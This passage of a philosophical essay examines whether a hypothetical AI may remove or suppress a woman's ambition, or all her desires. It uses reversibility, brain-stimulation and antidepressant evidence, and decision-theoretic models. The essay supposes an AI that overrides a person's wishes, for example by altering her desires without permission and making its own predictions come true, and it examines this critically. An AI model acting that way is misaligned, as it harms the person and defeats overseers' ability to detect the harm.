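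Harman traces this reasoning to a principle called Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should already prefer something if she reasonably expects that she will later prefer it, that the preference will be reasonable, and that she will be no worse placed to know or evaluate the facts. A similar principle about beliefs is plausible because beliefs aim at the truth and the truth does not change, so a person can treat her later self as an expert. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change without anyone learning anything new, because it depends partly on whom a person loves and what she has become. So the young mother is right to be glad that she has her child, even though she would have been wrong to want one at fourteen.

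The girl would be glad whichever choice she made, because if she waited until her twenties she would love the child she had then. The reasoning therefore supports both having a baby now and waiting. Harman thinks this is only part of the problem. When people expect to be glad either way, they tend to conclude that either choice is reasonable, but it is not reasonable to have a baby at fourteen.

If Ruth met someone she loves on one of her free evenings, she could reasonably be glad that she wasn't practising scales that night, but this would not show that the AI had been right to remove her ambition. Harman thinks such gladness is usually a sign that the choice was the best one, but that it becomes unreliable when it depends on an attachment or a character that the choice itself produced. Losing an ambition after twenty-two years would quite likely produce both.

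In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) considers people who use this reasoning to justify what they do to someone else, especially parents deciding for their children. A parent who says "you'll be glad I did it" means that the treatment is permissible, even if it is not the best thing the parent could have done. Howard cites a supposedly true story from the journalist A. J. Liebling, in which an old circus clown blesses his father for breaking his legs when he was a child to make him walk comically. Even if the father could have predicted his son's gratitude, he should not have done it.

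Rawls imagined a psychiatrist whose treatment changes a patient's philosophical beliefs, after which she approves of both the new beliefs and the treatment. Rawls thought her approval irrelevant to whether the treatment was justified. Howard explains that it looks suspicious because the psychiatrist justifies the treatment by saying that she will be glad of it, and explains her gladness by saying that he treated her. But Howard thinks Rawls goes too far, because everyone's values have causes. A child whose parents make her learn the piano may come to love music as a result, and she can then explain what is good about it. By the same standard, Ruth's approval should count for something if she can say what is better about her life, and for very little if the AI implanted the approval when it removed the ambition.

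Howard proposes considering how the person would feel in every relevant future. The clown's father thought only about a son with broken legs. A son with sound legs would presumably have been glad of them too, and horrified to learn what his father had considered doing. The AI should likewise ask how Ruth would feel at fifty if it removed her ambition, if it left her alone and if it helped her join a chorus. If she would be glad in all three futures, her gladness is no reason to choose removal. If the AI removed all her desires, she would be neither glad nor sorry, so she would have no attitude to compare with her attitudes in the other futures. The AI would be wrong to count that absence as approval.

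Ruth might also be glad of the result without approving of the decision. Howard imagines a parent who gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child can be happy to have the money and still think the parent shouldn't have taken the risk. Ruth, too, might enjoy her evenings and still think the AI had no right to interfere. A survey that asked only whether she was happy would miss her objection. Parents predict what their children will think partly because small children cannot decide for themselves, but Ruth is forty-one, and the AI can ask her before it does anything.

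Gradual adaptation can also lead people to approve of their situation. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who live with lasting deprivation often learn to want little and complain little, so their contentment is a poor guide to how well they are doing. Philosophers call the resulting desires adaptive preferences. Someone who suspected that a poor woman had adapted could offer her more and see whether she began to want it. This test would not work on Ruth after all her desires had been removed, because she would not want anything she was offered.

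### What an AI could predict

A good enough AI might try to predict how Ruth would feel before it changed anything. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that AI cannot make it rational to choose either way in a transformative choice. In such a choice, a person cannot evaluate the outcome until she has experienced it, and the experience may also change what she values. The standard example is becoming a parent.

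Villiger examines a tool that bioethicists have proposed for patients who cannot speak for themselves. It would use the choices of similar people and the patient's own emails and posts to predict which treatment the patient would want. If someone used the tool to predict whether she would like being a parent, it would need a generalisation as well as her own data, for example that people who watch a lot of baby videos tend to enjoy parenthood. If the generalisation comes from other people, her data only help to place her in a group, and the prediction reflects how that group values parenthood. If it comes from her own past choices, the prediction reflects her own values but not how she values parenthood, which she has never experienced.

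In Ruth's case, the AI could study singers who gave up singing, or it could study her diaries, which cover twenty-two years in which she always wanted to sing. Villiger's standard seems too strict if the AI only needs evidence. If nine out of ten former singers who resembled Ruth slept better after giving up, that would be worth knowing, even though their sleep doesn't reflect her values. But Villiger also argues that even accurate predictions would leave open how much weight a person's present preferences should have compared with her future ones. This question is normative, and Carroll and colleagues' comparison of eight ways to answer it suggests that more data would not settle it.

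Villiger is also sceptical about digital twins, which are language models trained on one person's writing. The AI could in principle build a twin of Ruth, change it to represent her without the ambition and let her talk to it. Villiger doubts that talking to the twin would bring her any closer to her future self than talking to a similar person who had really gone through the change. A twin of Ruth without any desires would be even less helpful. It would have learned to write from people who wanted things, so it might well be more talkative than Ruth would be without desires.

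An AI that can change people can make its own predictions come true. Villiger, citing Nathaniel Sharadin, makes this point about film recommenders that shift viewers' tastes. If an AI predicted that Ruth would never ask for her desires back, it could make this much more likely by removing all of them.

### How much an objection or a silence should count

An objection is evidence only to the extent that it is more likely on one account than on the other. Let *a* be the probability that Ruth objects if the authority account is right, and *c* the probability that she objects if the craving account is right. The AI begins, as before, with a credence of 0.6 in the craving account. By Bayes' theorem, its credence after an objection should be

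0.6*c* ÷ (0.6*c* + 0.4*a*).

If she does not object, the AI should use 1 − *c* and 1 − *a* in place of *c* and *a*. The probabilities below are only illustrative.

| When Ruth could object | *a* | *c* | Credence in the craving account if she objects | Credence if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After total removal, without prompting | 0 | 0 | cannot arise | 0.60 |
| After total removal, when the AI asks, if she can still judge | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
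| Before any removal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After losing only the ambition | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| After living both with and without the ambition | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

If Ruth is certain to stay silent after total removal whichever account is correct, her silence leaves the AI's credence at 0.6. Seven years of silence would be no more informative than a week, and silence from more people wouldn't help either. If an AI removed all the desires of a thousand people and none of them complained, its safety record would look perfect, but its developers would have no evidence about whether it had harmed anyone. Asking Ruth directly would help a little if she could still judge, because she might apply her old standards from memory.

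Before any removal, Ruth will probably defend her ambition whether it has authority or is only a craving, so her refusal is equally likely either way and is no evidence for either account. This doesn't mean that the AI may ignore it. In the off-switch model from AI research, a machine defers to a person because her decision to stop it is informative. But if Ruth's existing desires should decide what happens to her, her refusal binds the AI even when the AI learns nothing from it.

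If Ruth has lost only her ambition, she is likely to approve of the change on both accounts, for the reasons Harman gives, so her approval raises the AI's credence only from 0.60 to 0.63. An objection would be more surprising and would lower it to 0.43. An AI should therefore pay more attention to the few people who regret such a change than to the many who are pleased, provided that those who regret it can still say so.

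The most informative witness is someone who has lived both with and without the desire and can still care about the difference. With the probabilities in the table, an objection from Ruth under those conditions lowers the AI's credence to 0.30, and no objection raises it to 0.80. On the earlier figures, removing the ambition would then be worth −4 a year if she objected and +6 a year if she did not. She has a 0.6 chance of not objecting. If the AI takes a year to get this evidence and removes the ambition only if she does not object, it can expect 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 in the second year. That is slightly less than the 4 it would expect over two years from removing the ambition immediately. Over ten years, however, getting the evidence first would be worth 32.4, compared with 20 for immediate removal.

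Ruth could become such a witness without permanent loss if she agreed to let the AI suppress her ambition for a month. Some patients with brain stimulators, which doctors can switch on and off, have already lived both ways. But her answer might depend on when the AI asked. During the month, she might not miss singing because she would have no desire to sing. Afterwards, her ambition would return and she might defend it as she did before. Someone who accepts the craving account could therefore say that, even if the account were true, the probability that she would object is 0.6 rather than 0.2. An objection would then lower the AI's credence in the account only to 0.56, and the AI would still favour removal. The AI could reduce this problem by asking her both during the month and some weeks after it, and by giving most weight to an answer that stayed the same.

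## What it takes to reverse the removal of a desire

An AI could question Ruth during a month without her ambition and again after the ambition returned. The ambition can return only if the suppression leaves it recoverable and something ends the suppression. Doctors already face both problems, because some treatments change what patients want, and the change is supposed to end when someone turns off an electric current or stops taking a tablet.

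### Temporary changes and controllable ones

In *No going back?*, Pugh (2019) distinguishes two senses of "reversible". In the weaker sense, a change is reversible if it is not permanent. In the stronger sense, which Pugh calls "full-blooded", someone must also have some control over whether and when the earlier state returns. A common cold is reversible only in the weaker sense, because it will end but the patient has little control over when.

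Suppose the AI suppressed Ruth's ambition with a drug that wears off after about a month and has no antidote. The change would be temporary. An implant with a switch would allow controllable reversal, so if she found the second week unbearable, she could end the change then.

According to Pugh, any single effect is either permanent or not, but a treatment with many effects can be more or less reversible overall. Permanent effects also differ in importance. Losing a limb to amputation matters more than having a scar from minor surgery. Every treatment is also irreversible in the sense that the patient will always have had it. Pugh mostly sets this aside as trivial, but it would matter to Ruth if the month fell in the spring, because getting her ambition back in May would not give her back the auditions she had missed.

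### The dispute over brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes in the brain and connect them to a stimulator in the chest. Doctors mostly use it for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and researchers have tried it for depression, anorexia and other psychiatric conditions. The older alternative is lesioning, in which a surgeon destroys a small area of brain tissue. Lesioning is cheaper and leaves no device to maintain, but supporters of stimulation often prefer it because they regard it as reversible.

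Stahl, Cabrera and Gibb challenge this in *Should DBS for Psychiatric Disorders be Considered a Form of Psychosurgery?* They argue that deep brain stimulation for psychiatric disorders is a form of psychosurgery and that the law should regulate it as such. One of their reasons is that merely inserting the electrodes can cause irreparable brain damage.

Pugh accepts this and adds more evidence for their view. Some patients with movement disorders who had received stimulation for more than four and a half years stayed better after it stopped, perhaps because their brains had reorganised. Two patients treated for chronic pain developed epilepsy. There is also little evidence about what happens over decades. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a 2024 review of 61 people with Parkinson's disease, mentions a case report in which depression began soon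 after surgery and did not improve when the stimulation stopped.

Pugh replies that Stahl and colleagues have refuted only the claim that stimulation is wholly reversible. They would also need to show that its permanent effects matter as much as those of a lesion. Many of stimulation's important effects, good and bad, depend on the current, at least in the short term. The lasting improvements appeared only after years of treatment, and an earlier study found nothing similar after six months, so those patients had plenty of time to stop. This seems right about patients who would stop if they disliked the effects, but having years to stop would help someone much less if the treatment had removed any wish to.

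The evidence also suggests that suppressing Ruth's ambition for a long time would be riskier than suppressing it briefly. If her brain adapted, the suppression could end up removing her ambition, even though no one had decided to remove it.

Pugh concedes that welfare alone does not clearly favour stimulation over lesioning. Other things being equal, a permanent harm is worse than a temporary one, but a permanent benefit is also better than an equal benefit that lasts only while a device keeps working. Defenders of the craving account will welcome this, since they already count permanence as a merit when the change is good.

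Pugh therefore relies more on autonomy. A patient with a stimulator can decide repeatedly whether to continue. If she accepted the risk of a side effect but finds the effect intolerable, she can stop. She can also experience a radically different state without committing to it, which partly answers the worry that nobody can evaluate a transformative choice in advance.

A month might still give Ruth a misleading impression. Pugh describes a "burden of normality", the difficulty some patients have adjusting when treatment relieves an illness that had dominated their lives. Ruth might not know what to do with her first free evenings, but feel much better by the sixth month. More seriously, every benefit Pugh lists is for someone who still has preferences about her treatment. If the AI suppressed all of Ruth's desires and gave her the switch, she would have no desire to use it.

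### A patient who chose with the stimulation off

Pugh's main example is a Dutch case that the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and three colleagues reported in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). The patient was a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after he began stimulation, it made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts. A mood stabiliser did not help, and his doctors judged him incompetent to make his own decisions.

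When the doctors adjusted the stimulator, his mood became normal and his insight returned, but his movement became so much worse that he could not leave his bed. They could find no setting between the two states. He could live in a nursing home, severely disabled but mentally well, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and look after himself reasonably well. After a thorough ethical review, the doctors put the choice to him with the stimulation off, when they considered him competent. He chose to have it on. As he wished, they had him legally committed to a long-stay ward at the regional psychiatric hospital.

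Philosophers disagree about what made his choice important. Felicitas Kraemer discusses the case in terms of authenticity and Walter Glannon in terms of autonomy, as Richter (2026) notes in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*. Richter finds the discrepancy somewhat speculative, partly because Kraemer's conclusions rest on one patient's testimony.

On either reading, the man had an advantage that few people have when they make a transformative choice. He had lived in both states and could return to the one in which he was competent to compare them. But while competent, he chose the other state, in which he would lose that competence. If he had changed his mind on the ward, his doctors would have had to turn the stimulation down again before they could treat his new choice as competent.

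His doctors also controlled the settings. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, point out that patients have less control over stimulation than over other treatments. Someone taking tablets can stop at once, and someone in psychotherapy can ignore the advice, but a patient with a stimulator depends largely on a doctor to change it. In practice, full-blooded reversibility may mean that someone else can reverse the change. If an AI suppressed Ruth's ambition, she would probably depend on the AI to restore it.

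The case is reassuring about Ruth's ambition, because it shows that doctors can move a person between two states and ask for a decision in the better-informed one. It is much less reassuring about removing all of a person's desires, because this patient still had plenty of desires while manic, and other people were likely to notice him.

### Asking in both states

*On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) proposes making such checks routine. If a patient with a stimulator seems unable to make a decision, her doctors should try changing its setting, since that might restore her ability. If she can decide, they should offer to ask her again in the other state, because stimulation can also affect which option a competent patient prefers.

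Meier and D'Sa illustrate this with a fictional patient who has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. Her stimulator helps her movement but lowers her mood. When it is on, she prefers a simple operation that would make her more comfortable without removing the cancer, but when it is off, she feels able to face a harder one that might remove it. She understands her options well both times, so testing her competence cannot settle which preference to follow. They offer five ways to proceed.

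| Strategy | Reason for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the answer she gives in her usual state | It reflects what she prefers most of the time | Her usual state may change after the decision |
| Follow her latest answer | She has had the most time and information | She may have spent very little time in the state in which she gives it |
| Follow her earliest answer | It often comes from her usual state | She had the least time and information, and the law would have to change |
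| Record her reasons in one state and show them to her in the other | She may reach an agreement with herself | It takes a lot of time, and she is always in one state or the other when she judges |
| Change the options until she chooses the same one in both states | The conflict disappears | Doctors can't redesign treatments at will, and she may end up with little real choice |

Meier and D'Sa do not recommend one strategy over the others, because the choice depends on what makes a preference authentic. They also warn against assuming that the answer a person gives with the stimulator off is the authentic one, since a device can become part of who someone is.

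Ruth usually wants to sing, so the first strategy would protect her ambition, at least until she had lived without it long enough for its absence to become usual. Following her latest answer would let the AI determine the result by deciding when to stop asking. Showing her a recording seems more promising. During the month, she could explain why she was enjoying her evenings, and in June, with her ambition back, she could listen to the recording and reply. But patients often can't tell which of their reasons come from the stimulation, and Ruth might find her two explanations equally convincing.

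It might work best for the AI to change the options by looking for one that Ruth would accept with or without the ambition. For example, it could suppress the ambition for a few weeks after each rejection and leave it alone for the rest of the year. She would keep singing and auditioning but avoid the worst of April.

If the AI suppressed all Ruth's desires, none of these strategies would help, because she would have no preference in that state to compare with her old one. Meier and D'Sa also consider checks less suitable when doctors use stimulation to treat a psychiatric disorder, because turning off the stimulation may cause extreme distress. This concern applies even if the AI suppressed only Ruth's ambition. It would be doing so because the ambition distressed her, so each check would bring back some of the misery.

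### When a lost desire does not come back

Some antidepressants provide evidence about whether a lost desire returns once its cause is gone. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs) and the related SNRIs often reduce sexual desire and cause other sexual problems. These effects usually end when the patient stops taking the drug, but in some people they continue, a condition researchers call post-SSRI sexual dysfunction (PSSD).

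Nobody knows how common post-SSRI sexual dysfunction is. *The Off-Label Use of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors for Sexual Behavior Management*, a 2025 review, found estimates from 0.46 to 26.3 per cent of users, and cited a systematic review that concluded the data were too poor for an accurate figure. Medsafe's *Update on sexual dysfunction (post SSRI sexual dysfunction, PSSD)* (2026), a review by New Zealand's medicines regulator, explains some of the uncertainty. The 0.46 per cent comes from Israeli health records, in which four of 866 men who had taken these antidepressants met the researchers' criteria. The researchers identified cases from prescriptions for erection drugs, so they would have missed women and anyone who had simply stopped wanting sex.

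A survey of young people from sexual and gender minorities in Canada and the United States found a much higher figure. Of the 707 who had stopped taking antidepressants, 93 (about 13 per cent) reported persistent genital numbness. Only one person did in a comparison group of about a hundred who had taken other psychiatric drugs. But the survey measured numbness, not desire, and the comparison group was so small that the estimated difference in risk is very imprecise.

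The best evidence about desire itself comes from people who had already reported a problem, so it cannot show how often the problem occurs. The Dutch centre that collects reports of side effects received 86 from people who had not recovered after stopping an SSRI. Loss or reduction of desire was the most common complaint, with 53 reports, and the median time since stopping was sixteen months. Depression also reduces sexual desire, so the cause is hard to identify, although some of these patients said their desire had not returned after their depression lifted. An online survey of 239 people with persistent symptoms was slightly more encouraging, with symptoms improving over time in 45 per cent, staying the same in 13 per cent and getting worse in 24 per cent.

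Regulators have mostly responded by warning patients. Health Canada concluded in 2021 that it could neither confirm nor rule out that the drugs were the cause. The MHRA's *Patient and family experiences inform antidepressant safety information review* reports that in December 2025 the British regulator's expert advisers recommended updating the leaflets for certain antidepressants to reflect emerging evidence that sexual problems may continue after treatment. *FOI 26-3268* (2026), from the Australian regulator, the TGA, lists only ten Australian reports coded as PSSD between 2024 and June 2026, but this is weak evidence that the condition is rare, because many patients never report such problems. *Sexual dysfunction associated with antidepressants and antipsychotics*, a 2026 review, suggests mentioning the risk when patients consent to treatment, but considers the evidence too weak for that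 risk alone to determine which drug they start with.

Appetite seems to return more readily after people stop taking GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide, which many use to lose weight. Users often say that they think about food much less while taking the drug, and that the thoughts come back when they stop. How often appetite returns in full is uncertain, because much of the evidence comes from users' own accounts, and weight, which is easier to measure, is only an indirect sign of appetite.

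So an AI could not assume that Ruth's ambition would return once the AI stopped suppressing it. The SSRI evidence also bears on whether she would ask for it back. Many people who have lost their sexual desire clearly mind losing it. Patients sent 80 of the 86 Dutch reports, and one woman recalled that sex had been a good outlet and had relaxed her. They still wanted relationships, pleasure and their old selves, and these desires gave them reasons to miss the one they had lost. Ruth might miss her ambition in the same way if everything else she wanted were intact. However, people who had lost the desire and stopped caring would be unlikely to file a report, so we can't tell from these figures how many such people there are.

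A request to restore a desire works only if someone takes it seriously and knows how to act on it. In *It’s taken away the most fundamental things about being human*, Brugi, Budd and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people in the United Kingdom with PSSD, who described feeling emotionally numb and said that professionals had dismissed them. The respondents to the online survey had tried other medicines, supplements and counselling without clear success.

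### What a suppression is worth if nobody ends it

The two-year example, with a credence of 0.6 in the craving account and gains or losses of 10 a year, shows how much this matters. Suppose the AI suppresses the ambition for a year and learns by the end of that year which account is right.

If the AI can lift the suppression when it turns out to have been a mistake, the total is 8, the same as for a removal that the AI could undo without loss. Waiting and learning gives 6. But if the suppression ends only when Ruth asks, and she never asks, the second year is worth only 2, like the first, and the total is 4, the same as for permanent removal.

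| What happens after the first year | Year one | Year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI lifts the suppression if it was a mistake | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Only a request from Ruth can lift it, and she never makes one | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| It expires, and the AI renews it if it was helping | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| It expires, and nobody renews it | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If someone lifts a mistaken suppression with probability *q*, suppressing the ambition is worth 4 + 4*q*, which is better than waiting only if *q* is above one half. Suppression might also keep the AI from learning the truth. If the AI learns it with probability *r*, suppression is worth 4 + 4*rq*. When both probabilities are 0.7, that is 5.96, slightly less than the 6 from waiting if waiting were certain to reveal the truth. If waiting also had only a 0.7 chance of revealing it, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8, and suppression would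 be better.

The possibility that the ambition won't return matters less on these figures. If a suppression becomes permanent with probability *k*, it is worth 8 − 4*k*. The estimates for SSRIs concern a different kind of desire and may be badly wrong, but even the highest, 26.3 per cent, would reduce the value only to about 6.9. A suppression that usually wears off but is occasionally permanent can therefore be much better than one that would lift completely, but only if somebody asked.

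An expiry date has the opposite risk, that a helpful suppression may end. In the second year this is the worse failure, because the AI thinks the craving account is more likely to be right, but someone can correct it later. If the AI renewed a helpful suppression one year late, it could expect a total of 2 + 0 + 8 × 6 = 50 over ten years, compared with only 20 if it waited for a request that never came.

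### Four ways to bring a desire back

The simplest arrangement is to restore Ruth's ambition when she asks. This respects her judgement and might work if she has lost only the ambition, because she might miss it, as some patients missed their sexual desire. It would probably fail if she were content without opera, because she would have no reason to ask even if the change had been a mistake. It would fail completely if all her desires had been suppressed, because she would have no desire to ask.

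Ruth could instead leave a directive telling the AI to restore her ambition on the first of June, whatever she says in May. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas until they were past the Sirens. A directive doesn't depend on what she wants later, but she has to write it before she knows what life without the ambition is like.

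Ruth's directive may also have no legal force. As Meier and D'Sa explain, a competent patient's earlier decision cannot bind her under present law, so if Ruth had lost only her ambition, she could cancel the directive in May. Total suppression might be different, because in England and Wales a person can make a decision only if she can understand, remember and weigh the relevant information and communicate her choice. Ruth might understand and remember everything about her old life, but I doubt she could weigh anything if nothing mattered to her. Her directive might therefore remain in force after total suppression, when she would need it most.

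A third party, such as Ruth's sister, could ask on her behalf. Her sister would probably notice the loss of all Ruth's desires, but she would be less reliable about the ambition. After two decades of hearing about auditions, she might like Ruth better without it, or she might want it back because she always enjoyed having a singer in the family. Meier and D'Sa note that consulting a relative introduces its own influences, and that a competent patient would have to consent. An independent doctor would have fewer personal interests but would know Ruth less well. Whoever asked would also need continuing access to the means of reversal. Leentjens and colleagues point out that patients with stimulators often depend on very few centres, and Ruth might depend on a single company's AI.

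A change that wears off by itself will end even if nobody wants it to. Semaglutide for weight loss is usually injected weekly, so someone who loses interest in the treatment will probably get his appetite back after a while without asking for it. Pugh has good reasons to prefer controllable reversal to a change that merely ends by itself, but those reasons apply only if the patient will use the control. Someone without desires would not use it, so a drug that wears off would be safer for him than an implant he has to switch off, even if the drug has no antidote.

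The expiry date protects Ruth only if the suppression ends when she does nothing. If the AI could renew it every month because she had not objected, it could in effect remove the ambition permanently. The AI should renew the suppression only after the ambition has returned and Ruth, knowing what the month was like, has asked for another. This will sometimes deny her relief, because if the craving account is right, the returning ambition may lead her to refuse. If the AI suppressed a single ambition, it could combine the expiry date with a right for Ruth to end the suppression early. If it suppressed all her desires, it would need the expiry date, and could use a directive or her sister as a backup.

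### Giving a desire back to someone who does not want it

On the twenty-ninth day, Ruth might tell the AI that she has never felt better and does not want her ambition back. If her existing desires should decide what happens to her, the AI seems to wrong her by letting her ambition return. Meier and D'Sa similarly say of stimulators that doctors may recommend a check in the other state but cannot insist that a competent patient accept one.

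But letting a drug wear off is different from giving Ruth a new one. She agreed to a month, and a doctor does not usually wrong a patient by declining to extend a prescription, particularly if the patient can ask again in a few weeks. The AI should have told Ruth at the start that her ambition would return even if she no longer wanted it. If it didn't, she would have a much stronger complaint.

The situation is harder if the AI removed her ambition without permission and she is now glad. The AI is like a thief who stole a watch and also the owner's wish to have it back. Her lack of interest in regaining the ambition results from the wrong the AI did her, so the AI can't use it as an excuse. But forcing the ambition on her would change her desires against her will a second time. The AI should tell her what it did, offer to restore the ambition and perhaps suggest a trial month with it. If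 she understands the offer and refuses, the AI should accept her answer. This is especially clear after several years, when she may have a new job and a partner she met on a free evening.

Without any desires after total removal, Ruth would want neither to get them back nor to stay without them. Restoring them could not go against anything she then wanted. But this alone would not permit the AI to do as it likes, because if it did, leaving her to burn in the sun could not wrong her either. An authority account that protects her at all must give some weight to what she used to want, and nearly all of that supports restoration.

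An antifrustrationist would object that restoring Ruth's desires creates new frustrations, much as the pill harms Kate if nobody paints the tree. A Buddhist might want the AI to restore her affection for her sister but not her ambition. An AI that is uncertain which of them is right has a reason to restore her desires that does not depend on any of these accounts, because Ruth can ask to lose them again if restoring them was a mistake, but she will never complain if the mistake was leaving her without them. But she would probably be glad to have them back whichever account is right, so her gladness would not prove that the AI had chosen well.

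The AI might not have to restore everything at once. It could bring back just enough for Ruth to care about the question, and then ask her which of her other desires she wanted back. But her answer would depend on which desire it restored first. If it began with her love for her sister, she would probably want her Sundays back and might be willing to accept the rest. If it began with her wish to be free of the misery, she might tell it to stop there.

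## What waiting costs, and when precaution fails

Defenders of a craving account have a good argument against waiting. If they are right about Ruth's ambition, another year of it means another year of envy, another rejection and perhaps a third promotion turned down, and nobody can undo that year. An AI that is unsure whether to remove her desires also seems to have a strong reason to wait, since nobody can be sure of restoring them. But an advocate of caution who considers only that loss seems to have already sided against the craving account.

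The two-year example did count this suffering. If the AI waits, the person permanently loses a year of relief, worth 10 if the craving account is right. But the example subtracted nothing more for the permanence of that loss, because economists give extra weight to irreversibility only when an act rules out a later choice. An AI that waits through a bad spring has the same options in June as before, but if it removes the ambition in March, it has no decision left to make in June.

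This reply fails if the suffering closes off choices. The dental practice may never offer Ruth another promotion, and years of misery could wear down her health or her sister's patience. In *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Saphores and Carr analyse a similar choice, in which a society can tolerate a long-lasting pollutant or spend money it cannot recover on equipment to control it. They find no simple rule in favour of waiting when uncertainty about the amount of pollutant is small, but find that the society should cut emissions at once when that uncertainty is large enough. *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* compares the same two kinds of loss for climate change and finds that the irreversible damage usually matters more than the irreversible spending. Whether Ruth's misery accumulates like a pollutant or passes is a factual question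 that the AI should try to answer before it decides to wait.

### How sure the AI would have to be

Let *s* be the AI's credence in the craving account and *T* the number of years that count. As before, removal is worth +10 a year if the craving account is right and −10 a year if the authority account is right. Removing the ambition now is worth 10*T*(2*s* − 1). If the AI instead waits a year, learns for certain which account is right and then acts on it, the total is 10*s*(*T* − 1). Removing it now is better when

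10*T*(2*s* − 1) > 10*s*(*T* − 1), which simplifies to *s* > *T*/(*T* + 1).

If the craving account is right, Ruth loses one year of relief by waiting. If the authority account is right, removing the ambition now causes her *T* years of loss. So the AI should act at once only if it thinks the craving account is more than *T* times as likely as the authority account. Its credence in the craving account must therefore exceed 2/3 when *T* is two, and about 0.91 when *T* is ten.

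Ruth is forty-one and might live another forty years, which would put the break-even credence at about 0.98. But *T* also depends on the inaction baseline. If her ambition would have faded by age fifty anyway, removal makes a difference for only nine years, and the break-even credence drops to 0.9.

Certainty after one year is a lot to expect. Suppose instead that the year's evidence points to the correct account with probability *e*, whichever account is correct. At a credence of 0.6, an AI that follows the evidence has a 0.6*e* chance of removing the ambition rightly and a 0.4(1 − *e*) chance of removing it wrongly, so each later year is worth 10*e* − 4. Over two years, waiting is worth more than the 4 from immediate removal only if the evidence is right more than 80 per cent of the time. Few kinds of evidence about Ruth are likely to be that reliable. Over a longer period, much less reliable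 evidence can still justify waiting.

| Years that count | Credence above which immediate removal is better, if a year's wait reveals the truth | How often the evidence must be right for waiting to be better, at a credence of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62% |
| 40 | 0.98 | 61% |

The last column never falls to 60 per cent, because evidence that weak would not give the AI a reason to change its mind.

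The severity of Ruth's suffering matters as much as the AI's credence. If the gain and the loss differ in size, the craving account has to be more than *T* × loss ÷ gain times as likely as the authority account. Suppose relief would mean a gain of 30 a year for her, while losing an ambition with authority would still mean a loss of 10. The break-even credence then falls from 0.91 to 0.77 if *T* is ten years, and from 0.67 to 0.40 if it is two. For someone in torment, the case for waiting a year could disappear. Ruth goes to work, sees her sister and has some good Octobers, so her suffering is probably not that severe.

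Defenders of the craving account can also object that the AI will never stop waiting, because if it has learned nothing by next spring, it can give the same argument for waiting another year. On these figures, though, the argument weakens as fewer years remain. At a credence of 0.6, waiting another year means an expected loss of 2, while learning the truth brings an expected gain of 4 for each year that remains afterwards. With ten years left, a 6 per cent chance of learning the truth in the first year is enough to justify waiting that year. With three years left, the chance has to be above 25 per cent, and with two left, above 50 per cent.

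Suppose the chance is 10 per cent every year. An AI with ten years ahead of it should then wait for four years and, if it still doesn't know, remove the ambition. It can expect a total of 23.6, compared with 20 for removing the ambition immediately and 20.9 for waiting until it learns the truth, however long that takes. An AI that asks Ruth to wait should therefore be able to tell her roughly when it will stop waiting. (If her existing desires should decide, it will still need her permission.)

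Most of the harm from waiting comes from leaving Ruth as she is. If the AI could relieve her just as well by suppressing the desire, and could keep learning and lift the suppression if it proved to be a mistake, then suppression would be better than immediate removal unless the AI were already certain that removal was right. Ruth's suffering is therefore a good reason to offer her relief soon, but it is a reason for permanent removal only if no reversible relief works.

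### When the prospect of learning does not favour restraint

The economists' result about land holds for Ruth's whole ambition, because the AI either removes it or leaves it alone. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proves that if it is already better to hold back from an all-or-nothing commitment, it is still better when the decision-maker can expect to learn more.

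Choices of degree are more complicated. Epstein considers a consumer who divides her wealth between three periods. She does not know what return her later savings will earn, but she will learn something about it before the second period. This gives her a reason to save more in the first period, so that she has more to invest when she is better informed. But better information also improves her prospects, which gives her a reason to worry less about the future and spend more now. Which effect is stronger depends on her relative risk aversion, a measure of how much she dislikes gambling with a given share of her wealth. She saves more if it is below 1 and less if it is above 1.

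Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, reach a similar result about a substance that may be toxic. A society benefits from consuming it now, and any harm comes later, in proportion to the total consumed. Research in the meantime may show how toxic it is. They find that the prospect of this research justifies consuming less now only if the society's absolute prudence exceeds twice its absolute risk aversion.

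Both terms describe the shape of a utility function *v*, which gives the welfare people get from each level of consumption. Absolute risk aversion, −*v*″/*v*′, measures how quickly further consumption loses value, and therefore how much people would pay to avoid a small gamble. Absolute prudence, −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how strongly a riskier future leads people to save more. People can dislike gambles without being prudent in this sense.

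In this model, research has two opposing effects on how much the society consumes now. The society expects to use the substance more sensibly later, so it can consume more now, and this effect is stronger the more risk-averse the society is. But research also makes the future more variable, because later consumption will depend on the findings, and a prudent society prepares for that by consuming less now.

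If relative risk aversion is constant, as in a common type of utility function, the condition holds only when relative risk aversion is below 1. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates range from 0.1 to 100. In their numerical example with a value of 0.5, a large improvement in the expected information reduces early consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 if the society cannot remove the substance from the environment. With a value of 2 and no such constraint, the same improvement increases early consumption.

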